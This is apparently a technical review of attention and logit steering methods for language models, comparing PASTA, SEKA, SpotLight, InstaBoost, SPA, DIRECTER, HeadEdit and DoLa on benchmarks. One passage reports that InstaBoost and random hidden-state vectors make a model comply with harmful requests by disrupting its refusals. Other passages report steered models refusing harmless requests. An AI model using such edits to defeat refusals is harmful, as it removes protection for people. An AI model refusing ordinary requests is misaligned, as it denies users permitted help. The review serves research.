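The most extreme case is Qwen3-4B on the stricter pronoun measure. The model scored 90.5% without steering, 93.3% with SEKA, 88.7% with random directions in the filtered heads, and 37.0% with random directions in all heads.

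Removing the filter lowered 12 of the 15 scores, but it raised Qwen3-14B's CounterFact score from 86.3% to 95.3%. On average, it made little difference on CounterFact, where even random directions in all heads nearly doubled the unsteered score. A random projection keeps roughly the same fraction of a vector in every direction, so it mostly makes the marked keys longer, which raises any attention score that was already positive. This crude emphasis is apparently enough when the marked sentence contains the whole answer. The choice of heads mattered much more for pronoun changing, which also requires the model to copy the biography.

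None of these runs used the learned directions to edit every head, so the filter's contribution to the full method is unknown. The filter can't always be essential, because tuning set the threshold to zero for Gemma3-12B on Bias in Bios, so SEKA edited every head, and the score still rose from 91.3% to 93.0%.

A variant, AdaSEKA, learns four sets of directions from different kinds of text and mixes them for each prompt. It still edits only selected heads. In each one, it compares the query at the prompt's last token with the main directions in each set and gives more weight to the sets that match better. Its averages on CounterFact and Bias in Bios were close to SEKA's. On pronoun changing it reached 96.9%, mainly because Gemma3-4B improved from 81.5% with SEKA to 93.8%.

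### PASTA with three sets of heads

Li and colleagues also combined PASTA's edit with SEKA's way of choosing heads. One version applied the distance test to the outputs of the attention heads. Another edited the query heads that share the key heads SEKA had selected. The table shows the results in per cent, in this order, followed by those from PASTA's original search.

| Model | CounterFact | Bias in Bios | Pronoun changing |
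|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.6 / 82.6 / 97.2 | 89.6 / 79.3 / 87.8 | 55.4 / 95.8 / 47.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1 / 78.2 / 92.7 | 86.3 / 77.3 / 81.0 | 62.9 / 98.9 / 82.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 69.5 / 50.1 / 76.8 | 85.5 / 75.0 / 88.5 | 85.5 / 78.8 / 91.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.7 / 78.4 / 74.3 | 71.4 / 82.6 / 78.0 | 67.4 / 21.9 / 16.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 68.3 / 68.3 / 62.7 | 94.7 / 94.7 / 76.2 | 65.5 / 65.7 / 68.5 |
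| Average | 71.8 / 71.5 / 80.7 | 85.5 / 81.8 / 82.3 | 67.3 / 72.2 / 61.0 |

The choice of heads changed the score by more than 10 points in 12 of the 15 cases. The original search, which tests every head, gave the best result in six, so it was often no better than a quick measurement of how far vectors move. No way of choosing heads was reliable. For example, the set that gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B almost perfect pronoun scores left Gemma3-4B at 22%, about half its unsteered score.

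On pronoun changing, PASTA's average came close to the unsteered model's 85.0% only because Li and colleagues took the best of the three sets of heads each time. A user who kept to any one method of selecting heads would have averaged between 61% and 72%. The result therefore depends on which heads are edited, enough to turn a useful edit into a harmful one.

### Gentler edits to every head

Two other methods avoid the search by steering every head in every layer. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, propose SpotLight, which sets a minimum share of attention for the marked text. If a head already gives it that much, SpotLight does nothing. If the head's share $m$ is below the target $\psi$, SpotLight adds $\log(\psi/m)$ to the attention scores of the marked tokens. After the softmax, the new share is

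$$m' = \frac{\psi}{1+\psi-m}$$

With the usual target of 10%, the marked tokens end up with between 9.1% and 10% of the attention in every head that started below the target. The share falls slightly short because raising the marked tokens' scores also increases the softmax denominator.

InstaBoost, an even simpler method from Guardieiro and colleagues, adds the same constant $B$ to the attention scores of the marked tokens in every head, which multiplies their weights by $M = e^B$ before rescaling. The table shows how the methods affect heads that start with different shares of attention on the marked text.

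| Share before | PASTA, α = 0.01 | SpotLight, target 10% | InstaBoost, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 67.1% | 9.3% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 20.0% | 71.4% |

This explains why steering all heads can work here even though it failed for PASTA. Once the marked text has a modest share of a head's attention, PASTA's edit leaves almost no attention for anything else. That is tolerable in a few dozen heads, because the others can still carry information from the rest of the prompt, but when every head is edited this way, little of that information gets through. SpotLight at this target leaves at least 90% of the attention for other text in every head it edits, and InstaBoost weakens the rest of the prompt by a factor of 10, compared with 100 for PASTA.

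InstaBoost is PASTA's formula applied to every head with a milder α, equal to $1/M$. Guardieiro and colleagues tried values of $M$ up to 20, so α was never below 0.05. PASTA therefore most likely fails on all heads because its edit is too strong, although no experiment has varied α on all heads while keeping the model and task fixed.

Guardieiro and colleagues argue that a constant boost makes head selection unnecessary, because heads that give the instruction almost no attention barely change. The top row of the table shows these small changes for InstaBoost. SpotLight, however, changes those heads the most, relative to their original attention to the instruction. Guardieiro and colleagues link the minimum attention that SpotLight enforces to answers that follow the instruction but ignore the user's question.

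### Results without head selection

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven instruction-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, the models met an average of 55.1% of the requirements without steering, 56.1% with PASTA and 62.0% with SpotLight. They also used HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two of ten passages, and marked the relevant facts. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 50.4% without steering to 51.7% with PASTA and 54.7% with SpotLight.

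PASTA edited 75 heads in every model, which is 7% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.5% in the 70-billion-parameter version. It might have done better with a number chosen for each model. But weak edits don't explain all of its problems, because in a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, PASTA made two models refuse all the harmless ones as well.

One experiment varied which heads SpotLight edits in Llama-3.1-8B. Editing one head, or all the heads in one layer, often scored worse on IFEval than no steering. Editing all heads did best, but editing just the head with the same number in every layer also beat the unsteered model. Heads that share a number are otherwise unrelated, so this amounts to editing 32 more or less arbitrary heads, one in each layer. With a gentle edit, reaching every layer seems to matter more than finding particular heads.

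Venkateswaran and Contractor also report that adding to the attention scores before the softmax works better than scaling the attention weights afterwards to reach the target. The two operations are equivalent if they use the same multiplier and the scaled weights are normalized to sum to one, so scaling may have done worse simply because it was a stronger edit. With a target of 50%, SpotLight can leave a head at 33%, whereas scaling would bring it to 50%.

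Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives average success in per cent, with a column for the model given the instruction but no steering.

| Type of task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a power- or wealth-seeking persona | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
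| Complying with harmful requests | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Answering factual questions | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

InstaBoost did best or nearly best on every type of task, but its settings were also the most flexible. Guardieiro and colleagues tuned $M$ on validation examples and allowed $M = 1$, which leaves the model unedited. This may be why InstaBoost's score on factual questions is identical to the unsteered model's. SpotLight had five possible targets, and PASTA had a fixed α and a fixed rule for choosing heads. That rule kept heads that ranked in the top 700 of 1,024 on every task, which is much looser than the top 300 to 500 that Zhang and colleagues had used for a model with as many heads.

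InstaBoost's largest lead is on harmful requests, where the instruction told the model to begin with "Sure" and answer even if the response might be harmful. Adding a random vector to the hidden state did better, at 82.5%, so success on this task may come as much from disrupting the model's refusals as from emphasising the instruction. Without this task, InstaBoost's lead is modest. PASTA and SpotLight perform about equally well, even though PASTA edits only selected heads and SpotLight edits them all.

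These experiments did not compare SpotLight or InstaBoost with SPA. SEKA outperformed SPA on every task and model, using heads selected by a quick measurement, but Li and colleagues tuned SEKA's threshold and strengths separately for each task and model.

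## How sensitive each method is to the strength of the edit

PASTA's strength depends on two settings. A smaller α takes more attention away from the unmarked text in each edited head, and a longer list of heads applies the edit in more places. Zhang and colleagues varied both on LLaMA-7B, using the JSON and pronoun tasks. As they added heads, the model obeyed the instruction more often, but past a certain point it named the wrong occupation more often and its text became more repetitive. They recommend editing 50 to 150 heads. Changing α made little difference, and they warn only against setting it to zero, which removes the unmarked text from the edited heads completely.

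This insensitivity to α is surprising given the formula. A head that starts with 10% of its attention on the marked text leaves 47% for everything else at α = 0.1, but only 8% at α = 0.01. The unedited heads can presumably supply what is missing if the task needs just one fact from the unmarked text, such as a person's occupation. Tasks that depend more heavily on that text are a harder test of whether the results stay insensitive to α.

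### Format against correctness

Kang and Kim (2026) ran such a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*. They created GSM8K-Format, in which the model must solve a GSM8K mathematics problem and return its solution and answer as JSON. They marked the formatting instruction and left the problem unmarked. They also ran IFEval and part of LIFBench, which tests instruction following with long inputs.

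Kang and Kim ran PASTA and SpotLight at two strengths each. They first used the settings they regarded as official, an α of 0.01 for PASTA and a target attention share of 30% for SpotLight. They then searched for the strengths that worked best on IFEval and used those on every benchmark. Both retuned strengths were weaker, with an α of 0.1 for PASTA and a target of 10% for SpotLight. The starred baselines in their tables use these retuned strengths.

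In the table below, the IFEval column gives the percentage of prompts whose answers met every requirement. The last column averages all seven scores that Kang and Kim report, including three not shown here.

| Method | IFEval | LIFBench, several documents | GSM8K-Format, valid JSON | GSM8K-Format, right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 73.5 | 40.9 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 70.0 |
| Asterisks around the instruction | 75.3 | 44.9 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 71.4 |
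| Few-shot prompting | 74.8 | 42.2 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 71.2 |
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | 66.7 | 22.5 | 99.2 | 48.1 | 62.3 |
| PASTA, α = 0.1 (starred) | 76.5 | 47.8 | 98.9 | 62.7 | 71.0 |
| SpotLight, 30% | 59.7 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 38.0 | 59.4 |
| SpotLight, 10% (starred) | 76.3 | 38.8 | 95.4 | 78.7 | 72.1 |

On this model and these tasks, PASTA's results depended heavily on α, which sets the strength of the edit. At its usual strength, PASTA oversteered the model, making nearly all the JSON valid but lowering the share of right answers by 35 points. The milder α kept the format almost perfect and recovered 15 of those points. It also turned a loss of 18 points on the LIFBench task into a gain of 7.

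PASTA was at a disadvantage in this experiment because Kang and Kim profiled it on only 10 examples for IFEval and GSM8K-Format and 11 for LIFBench, while the original method used 1,000 per task. They then edited 50 heads for each task. On ten examples, a head's accuracy can take only 11 values, so many of the model's 1,024 heads must tie and the final list is partly arbitrary. A full search might have found heads that did less damage. But poor head selection can't explain the losses from SpotLight, which edits every head without a search and, at its stronger setting, lost even more right answers than PASTA.

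The starred IFEval scores are probably a little too high, because Kang and Kim chose the strengths on the same benchmark. Even so, the two retuned methods averaged about the same as asterisks. Few-shot prompting also fixed the JSON format and raised the share of right answers instead of lowering it.

### Conflicting results for SpotLight

Venkateswaran and Contractor used a target of 10% in their main experiments and found that IFEval scores stayed fairly stable when they varied the target. This is hard to reconcile with the 14-point loss that Kang and Kim found at 30%. Kang and Kim wrote their own version of SpotLight because the original code was not public, so the two implementations may differ.

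The starting scores also differ widely. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B met every requirement in 42% of prompts in Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests and in 73.5% in Kang and Kim's, even though Venkateswaran and Contractor used the more lenient scoring. Each team used a different language model to rewrite the prompts so that the task was separate from the instructions. A model that misses most of its instructions has more to gain from extra emphasis, which could hide some of the harm from a strong edit.

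Venkateswaran and Contractor found that a higher target made models refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "blow up" on social media. An extreme target made the text incoherent.

A difference in strength may also explain why SpotLight's bias on the attention scores worked better than rescaling the attention weights. Rescaling got much worse as the target share of attention rose, which Venkateswaran and Contractor attribute to abrupt changes in how the heads distribute their attention. But rescaling always reaches the target, while the bias falls further short of it as the target rises. For a head that almost ignores the marked text, the bias falls short by about 1 percentage point at a target of 10%, 7 points at 30% and 17 points at 50%. A fair test would compare the two methods when they produce the same share of attention.

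### The best strength for SPA

In all their settings, Tian and Zhang found that SPA's Pass@1 rose as they increased ω from 1, reached a maximum and then fell. An ω of 1.25 improved Pass@1 in every setting. They consider the tuning stable because the best ω varied little when they split each benchmark into five subsets, with an average variance of 0.0046 on HumanEval and 0.0026 on MBPP.

The variation looks larger relative to the size of the edit. Since ω = 1 means no steering, the size of the edit is proportional to ω − 1. The table shows the range of the best values of ω − 1 across the five subsets.

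| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono 350M | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0 to 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

For CodeGen-Mono on HumanEval, the best edit was six times as strong on one subset as on another. For the smallest DeepSeek-Coder, the best choice on one subset was no steering. Some of this variation is chance, because a fifth of HumanEval is only about 33 tasks. CodeLlama differed more systematically between benchmarks, needing an edit roughly three times as strong on HumanEval as on MBPP.

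A poorly chosen ω reduced SPA's gains in these tests but did not eliminate them. With SPA on for every task, the average gain on HumanEval and HumanEval+ was 4.4 points when ω was tuned on those benchmarks and 2.0 when it was tuned on MBPP. On MBPP, using a value tuned on HumanEval reduced the gain only from 2.9 to 2.5. In the comparison with Self-Debugging and other prompting methods, a fixed ω for each model gained 5.0 points, compared with 7.7 for a tuned one. Reusing a tuned ω on a different model is riskier than reusing it on a different benchmark.

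### What a large ω does

SPA adds $(\omega-1)(z - z^{\text{mask}})$ to the logits, so a larger ω gives more weight to the difference between the original and masked runs, relative to the model's original logits. Suppose the right token has a logit of 6 in the original run and 5.5 in the masked run, and an absurd token has −2 and −9. The marked text raises the absurd token's logit by 7, but the token is still a poor choice. At ω = 1.25, the two tokens score about 6.1 and −0.25. At ω = 3, they score 7 and 12, so the absurd token becomes the more likely of the two. DExperts and SWAI avoid this by adjusting only tokens that are already fairly likely under the unsteered model. SPA, as Tian and Zhang define it, does not have this restriction.

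A large ω also amplifies random errors. If the logits of both runs contain independent errors of the same typical size, the errors in the combined logits are larger by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\omega^2 + (\omega-1)^2}$$

This is about 1.27 at ω = 1.25 and 2.24 at ω = 2. The real errors in the two runs are probably related, since the same model produces both, so they would partly cancel. But a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and a few can receive a large boost by accident.

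Greedy decoding ignores such tokens unless one ranks first. Beam search is more likely to include them because it also keeps lower-ranked continuations, and Tian and Zhang suspected amplified noise there. Ranking the texts by their original probabilities restored an average gain, but the results remained uneven. When the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder wrote ten programs per HumanEval task with SPA, it solved 86.4% of the tasks. It solved 88.5% with the single-program method, although that method had the advantage of using SPA only after a failed first attempt.

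Tian and Zhang also propose a version that gives each token its own strength, to make SPA more stable and remove the need for tuning. It multiplies the logit difference for token $t$ by

$$\omega_t = \lambda\,(1 - p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the token's original probability and λ is a fixed number. Tokens the model is confident about change little. In the Garnett example, "basketball" had a probability of 73% and "baseball" 27%, and masking the new fact gave differences of −1 and 5. With λ = 0.25, "basketball" ends at 4.93 and "baseball" at 4.91, so the outdated answer narrowly survives. Plain SPA with the corresponding strength, ω = 1.25, reversed the order.

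This version does little about noise, because almost every token in the vocabulary has a probability close to zero and so receives the full strength λ. The weights also favour unlikely tokens. If the marked text raises the logits of a likely and an unlikely token equally, plain SPA leaves the gap between them unchanged, but this version narrows it. Tian and Zhang give the formula without test results, and users still have to choose λ.

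### SWAI's peak

SWAI controls its strength through the constant bias it adds to the logits of the favoured tokens. An and colleagues tried four values on the reading-level task with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4o placed 64.7% of the texts in the intended class with a bias of 1.0 and 84.5% with a bias of 1.5, and accuracy fell again at 2.0 and 2.5. Although lowering the bias from 1.5 to 1.0 reduced accuracy by about 20 points, they describe the decline on either side as gradual and argue that the bias needs no careful tuning for each task. They tested only one task and one model.

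Restricting the choice to 100 likely tokens prevents the worst errors, but others can still occur. A long text contains many steps where only one next token makes sense, such as the second half of a word. Suppose that token has a probability of 99% and the favoured tokens share the remaining 1%. A bias of 1.5 raises the chance of a wrong token from 1% to about 4%, and a bias of 2.5 raises it to 11%, unless another sampling rule removes the unlikely tokens.

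SWAI's effect on fluency in the politeness task depended on the model. With the 8-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 18.6 for prompting and 25.9 for SWAI, which suggests that SWAI's text was less natural. With the 1-billion-parameter model, perplexity was lower for SWAI (31.9) than for prompting (38.8). SWAI also had lower perplexity than prompting on the reading-level task with both models. All these figures come from a bias of 1.5, so they do not show how quickly fluency declines as the bias grows.

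### How the failures differ

No experiment has varied the strength of an attention edit and a logit edit on the same task, so any comparison is indirect. The logit methods SPA and SWAI each have a best strength beyond which performance falls, as attention edits do, so the available results do not support the claim that logit edits are generally more stable. SPA's best strength depends on the task as well as the model. Setting ω, SPA's strength parameter, too high may also have caused its large losses on Bias in Bios.

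The two kinds of edit fail in different ways. A strong attention edit can remove information that later layers use, and the resulting answer may still look normal. For example, PASTA's wrong answers on GSM8K-Format came in valid JSON. A strong logit edit doesn't change how the model processes the prompt at that step, but it overrides the token the model would otherwise have produced.

The second kind of failure is easier to limit because the original logits are available for comparison. SWAI and DExperts, for example, restrict the edit to tokens that were plausible under the unsteered model. Making the same comparison for an attention edit requires also running the model without the edit.

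### Checking each steered token

Kang and Kim's own method, DIRECTER, makes that extra run. It edits attention inside the model, then uses the unsteered output to decide whether to accept the result. The edit multiplies the stored keys of the instruction's tokens by 100. Before generating the answer, DIRECTER ranks the layers by editing one at a time and measuring how much this changes the direction of the vectors entering and leaving the attention blocks throughout the model. Layers that cause larger changes rank higher.

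For each new token, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model without steering and find its two most likely tokens.
2. If the second token is less than half as likely as the first, skip steering and keep the unsteered prediction.
3. Otherwise, edit the keys in all layers and run the model again.
4. Accept the steered prediction if its top token had at least half the probability of the unsteered model's top token in the first run.
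5. If it did not, drop the lower-ranked half of the edited layers and try again. In a model with 32 layers, this means 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.
6. If every attempt fails, use the unsteered prediction.

Step 2 saves time without changing the result under greedy decoding, which Kang and Kim used throughout. If the second most likely token is too unlikely to pass the test in step 4, no other token can replace the most likely one.

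With its threshold β set to one half, DIRECTER can choose only a token whose original logit was within about 0.69 of the highest, however strong the attention edit. This is because a token with half the probability of another has a logit lower by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In the Garnett example, the gap between "basketball" and "baseball" is 1, so DIRECTER skips steering and gives the outdated answer. A β of 0.3 allows a gap of 1.2, so the edit could change the answer. The check therefore also blocks useful corrections when the model strongly favors a wrong answer. CounterFact, where PASTA made its largest gains, would test this directly, but Kang and Kim did not use it.

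DIRECTER starts each step from the unedited keys and values, so earlier accepted edits affect later steps only through their influence on which tokens were chosen. In this respect, it behaves like a logit adjustment.

The strength of the key-scaling edit depends more on the number of edited layers than on the scaling factor. Multiplying a key by 100 also multiplies its attention scores by 100. An instruction token with a score of 0.5 then has a score of 50 and receives nearly all of the head's attention, while one with a score of −0.5 has a score of −50 and receives almost none. Going beyond 100 changes little, and Kang and Kim found stable accuracy for factors from 10 to 100,000. Editing more layers increased the effect smoothly.

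### DIRECTER's results

With the same settings on every benchmark, DIRECTER met all requirements in 78.8% of IFEval prompts and scored 51.7% on LIFBench's multi-document task. On GSM8K-Format, 99.1% of its outputs were valid JSON and 86.9% had the right answer, so the better formatting didn't make its answers less accurate. Few-shot prompting did equally well on GSM8K-Format. DIRECTER's average over all seven scores was 76.5, more than four points above the next-best method.

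The check seems to account for this stability more than the edit itself does. When Kang and Kim removed the check and edited a fixed number of layers throughout, editing one or two layers helped slightly, but editing more caused a steep decline. With the check in place, changing β had a modest effect. Values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave 87.6%, 86.9% and 87.8% correct answers on GSM8K-Format. The average LIFBench score varied more, from 58.7 to 62.0, but stayed above the unsteered 57.6.

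In other ablations, the average of two IFEval scores was 77.5 without steering and 81.8 with DIRECTER. Ranking the layers at random gave 80.2, and reversing the ranking gave 79.0. Editing randomly chosen prompt tokens instead of the instruction gave 79.2, about two-fifths of the full gain. Some of those tokens may have belonged to the instruction. Almost any disturbance may also help a little when it can only affect the choice between tokens to which the model gives nearly equal probability.

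Kang and Kim also added the check to PASTA and SpotLight. PASTA's α started at 0.01 and rose to 0.1 and then 1 if the steered token failed the check. SpotLight's target started at 30% and fell by ten percentage points at a time. The check substantially reduced the damage that both methods did on IFEval at their original settings, though DIRECTER still did better. One prompt asked the model to repeat a sentence and then write a blog post. Without the check, the model steered with PASTA repeated the instruction to repeat the sentence and stopped. With the check, it repeated the right sentence and then wrote the post.

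Ratings of the answers also favor DIRECTER, but the size of its benefit is uncertain. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each IFEval answer completed its main task, ignoring the formatting rules. It accepted 84.8% of unsteered answers, 81.1% with the retuned PASTA and 91.7% with DIRECTER. Ten human annotators rated answers to 50 of the prompts and accepted 84.0% of unsteered answers, 81.5% with PASTA and 85.9% with DIRECTER, which puts DIRECTER ahead of the unsteered model by about one prompt in 50. They gave DIRECTER and the unsteered model the same average rating for writing quality, and PASTA a slightly lower one. The evidence that DIRECTER avoids harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the content.

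### Contrasting two steered runs

ASCD, a method for vision-language models, also intervenes on both attention and logits. It runs the model twice with attention steered differently and contrasts the two sets of logits. ASCD uses the second run to calculate the correction, whereas DIRECTER uses its unsteered run to test whether a correction is acceptable. Contrasting runs this way requires setting at least two strengths, one for the attention edits and one for the difference between the logits.

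### Correcting behaviour through the output matrix

*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second run. The "head" in the name is the model's output stage, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, not an attention head. The method is based on the idea that the final hidden state often contains the information needed for the right behaviour even when the logits favour the wrong one.

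He and colleagues began with pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, such as a helpful reply and a needless refusal. They recorded the final hidden states for both answers and calculated the difference for each pair. After subtracting the average difference, they used a standard decomposition to find the few directions along which the differences varied most. If the columns of $V$ are these directions and $h$ is the final hidden state, the new logits are

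$$z' = W_U\,(h - \alpha V V^\top h)$$

where α is the strength, again unrelated to PASTA's. The term $VV^\top h$ is the part of the hidden state that lies along the chosen directions. If $h$ has a component of 3 along one of them, an α of 0.5 reduces it to 1.5, an α of 1 removes it, and an α of 2 reverses it to −3. The stored matrix stays the same. Since the correction depends on $h$, it differs from prompt to prompt even though $V$ and α are fixed.

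The tests covered needless calls to external tools, refusals of harmless requests, and giving in to a user's false claims. HeadEdit raised accuracy on all three tasks with each of Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. It was the most accurate of five steering methods in seven of the nine combinations of task and model, and second in the other two. In all nine, it was more accurate than SADI-Head, which rescales selected attention heads according to the input. This is one of the few direct comparisons between editing attention heads and correcting the output.

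SADI-Head oversteered Llama on tool use. Without steering, the model called a tool in every case where it didn't need one. SADI-Head cut this rate to 5.8%, but overall accuracy, which also counts necessary calls, fell from 63.2% to 41.1%. HeadEdit cut the rate only to 68.3% but raised accuracy to 67.0%.

HeadEdit has a similar but milder trade-off. On Qwen3-4B, it reduced needless calls from 97.8% to 52.9% and raised accuracy from 57.0% to 66.1%. The unsteered model made 99.7% of the necessary calls. Together, these figures imply that the steered model made only about 81% of them.

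The directions matter as well as the strength. On Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues compared the learned directions with random ones, adjusted so that both changed the logits by the same typical amount. Only the learned directions consistently improved results on all three tasks. The directions and strength were partly reusable after further training. When He and colleagues trained the models on the same pairs of answers and then applied HeadEdit with its old directions and strength, accuracy rose in six of the nine combinations and fell by 1.1 to 4.0 points in the other three.

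He and colleagues tested for side effects by running Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with the settings from each of the three behavioural tasks. This gave six results per steering method. Four of HeadEdit's were within 1.1 points of the unsteered model. The other two came from the settings for resisting false claims, which lowered the MATH-500 score by 5.2 points (26 of 500 problems) but raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 3.8. Each of the four activation-steering methods, including SADI-Head, clearly dropped in at least one of its six results. HeadEdit stayed closer to the original model overall, but its loss on MATH-500 shows that an edit made after the last layer can still harm an unrelated ability.

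## What carries over to another model family

A steering method has a procedure, such as testing heads one by one or subtracting one set of logits from another, and settings, such as a list of heads or a steering strength. The procedure may run on a new model even if the old settings fail, and even well-chosen settings may bring little benefit. SPA's procedure is model-agnostic, as Tian and Zhang claim, but tests in their appendix show that its strength setting transfers badly between models.

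### Head numbers do not match

A head's number only records where the software stores it. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their matrices, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect two models trained from different random starting points to have the same function in the same place. That place may not exist in the other model, since the number of layers and heads varies. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, Falcon3-7B has 28 layers of 12, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32.

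In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), each of three small models had one head that attended to the previous token far more selectively than any other. It was head 9 of layer 6 in a model with 124 million parameters, head 2 of layer 3 in Pythia-160M, and head 2 of layer 5 in Pythia-410M. The layer differed even within the Pythia family.

The procedure for finding heads carries over to another model family better than the particular heads it finds. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran one screening procedure on instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The procedure switches off heads to find those whose removal hurts performance on one kind of prompt, such as arithmetic or dates, much more than on the others. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and prompt type, it found a set of five heads that passed this test. In two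 more, removing the heads also hurt performance on other kinds of prompt, and in the remaining three the search failed. The top head for questions about digits, for example, was in layer 28 of Llama but layer 15 of Mistral.

Finding such heads doesn't guarantee that editing them will have the intended effect. In Qwen, Quirke copied a head's state from a prompt about adding times into a prompt about subtracting them. This raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying the state from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The copied state apparently carried general context rather than the operation itself.

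Within a single training run, heads are more stable. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, selected the 36 heads of a small model whose attention patterns varied least between inputs. 30 or 31 of the heads selected a quarter of the way through training still qualified at the halfway point. A list of heads may therefore remain usable after some further training, although the test did not measure the effects of steering.

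### What a logit formula leaves open

SPA's formula subtracts one list of scores from another and works with a vocabulary of any size, but its mask token differs from model to model. SWAI needs a table of token scores, and the same token ID refers to different text in different vocabularies. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, Llama 3 has 128,256 and Qwen2.5-7B has 152,064. Rebuilding the table for a new vocabulary can use the same labelled texts, but it requires counting their tokens again with the new tokenizer. The steering strength in logit methods also has to suit the model.

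To test how well SPA's strength, ω, transfers, Tian and Zhang tuned it on one of five code models and used it on the other four. They also tuned it on one benchmark and used it on another with the same model. The table gives the average change in Pass@1, in percentage points, when SPA is applied to every task. Each column combines a benchmark with its stricter version.

| Where ω was tuned | HumanEval | MBPP |
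|---|---|---|
| Same model, same benchmark | +4.36 | +2.86 |
| Same model, other benchmark | +2.01 | +2.50 |
| Other model, same benchmark | −0.29 | +0.37 |

A steering strength ω tuned on one benchmark still gave a useful gain on another, but almost all of the gain disappeared when the model changed. Tian and Zhang conclude in the appendix that a strength tuned on one model is "hardly transferred to another". Their main text describes ω as "both tunable and transferable" and, in the next sentence, as generally model-dependent, but the appendix supports only transfer between benchmarks.

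Much of the problem is that the best strength on HumanEval varied widely between models. It was 1.05, 1.28 and 1.35 for the three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, from smallest to largest, 1.20 for CodeGen-Mono and 1.60 for CodeLlama. Measured by ω − 1, the best edit for the smallest DeepSeek-Coder was one-seventh as strong as for the largest and one-twelfth as strong as for CodeLlama.

The MBPP result is harder to explain because the best strengths there ranged only from 1.20 to 1.35. If Pass@1 has a single peak and an ω of 1.25 improves it in every setting, as Tian and Zhang report, then 1.20 and 1.25, the best values for three of the five models, should help all five. The other values, 1.30 and 1.35, would have to do considerable harm to pull the average down to 0.37. Either the peak is much sharper than it appears in the smooth tuning curves, or 1.25 is less dependable than Tian and Zhang imply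 in the main text.

A preset strength for each model worked better, keeping 5.0 of the 7.7 points that SPA gained with tuning. But Tian and Zhang set it by averaging values tuned on the same models and benchmarks, so the result does not show how well a preset would work on a new model. These figures also can't be compared directly with the table, because the 7.7-point gain comes from running SPA only on failed tasks.

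Other logit methods may be less sensitive. Context-aware decoding at a single strength improved models from four families on NQ-Swap, though that test favours strong correction. SPA's benefit varies as much with the task as with the model, as its mixed results on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 show.

### DoLa beyond the first Llama models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether steering methods carry over to other models. It covers three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method, DoLa, adjusts the output logits, and another, function vectors, uses the outputs of selected attention heads. Both had worked well in the original studies, which covered only a few models.

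DoLa is meant to make answers more factual. It applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. It then compares this early prediction with the final one. Among tokens that are reasonably likely, each gets the score

$$\log \frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

where $q$ is the probability of token $x$ at the given layer. At every step, the software chooses the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.

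Suppose a wrong answer's probability rises from 20% at an earlier layer to 40% at the final layer, while the right answer's rises from 5% to 30%. The ratio of final to earlier probability is 2 for the wrong answer and 6 for the right one, so DoLa picks the right answer. This works only if the right answer's probability grows by a larger factor than the wrong one's. If both had an earlier probability of 0.1%, the ratios would be 400 for the wrong answer and 300 for the right one, and DoLa would pick the wrong answer.

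Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. They used multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from FACTOR, which tests whether the model prefers the correct continuation of a news text. The table shows accuracy in per cent, without and with DoLa.

| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
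| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

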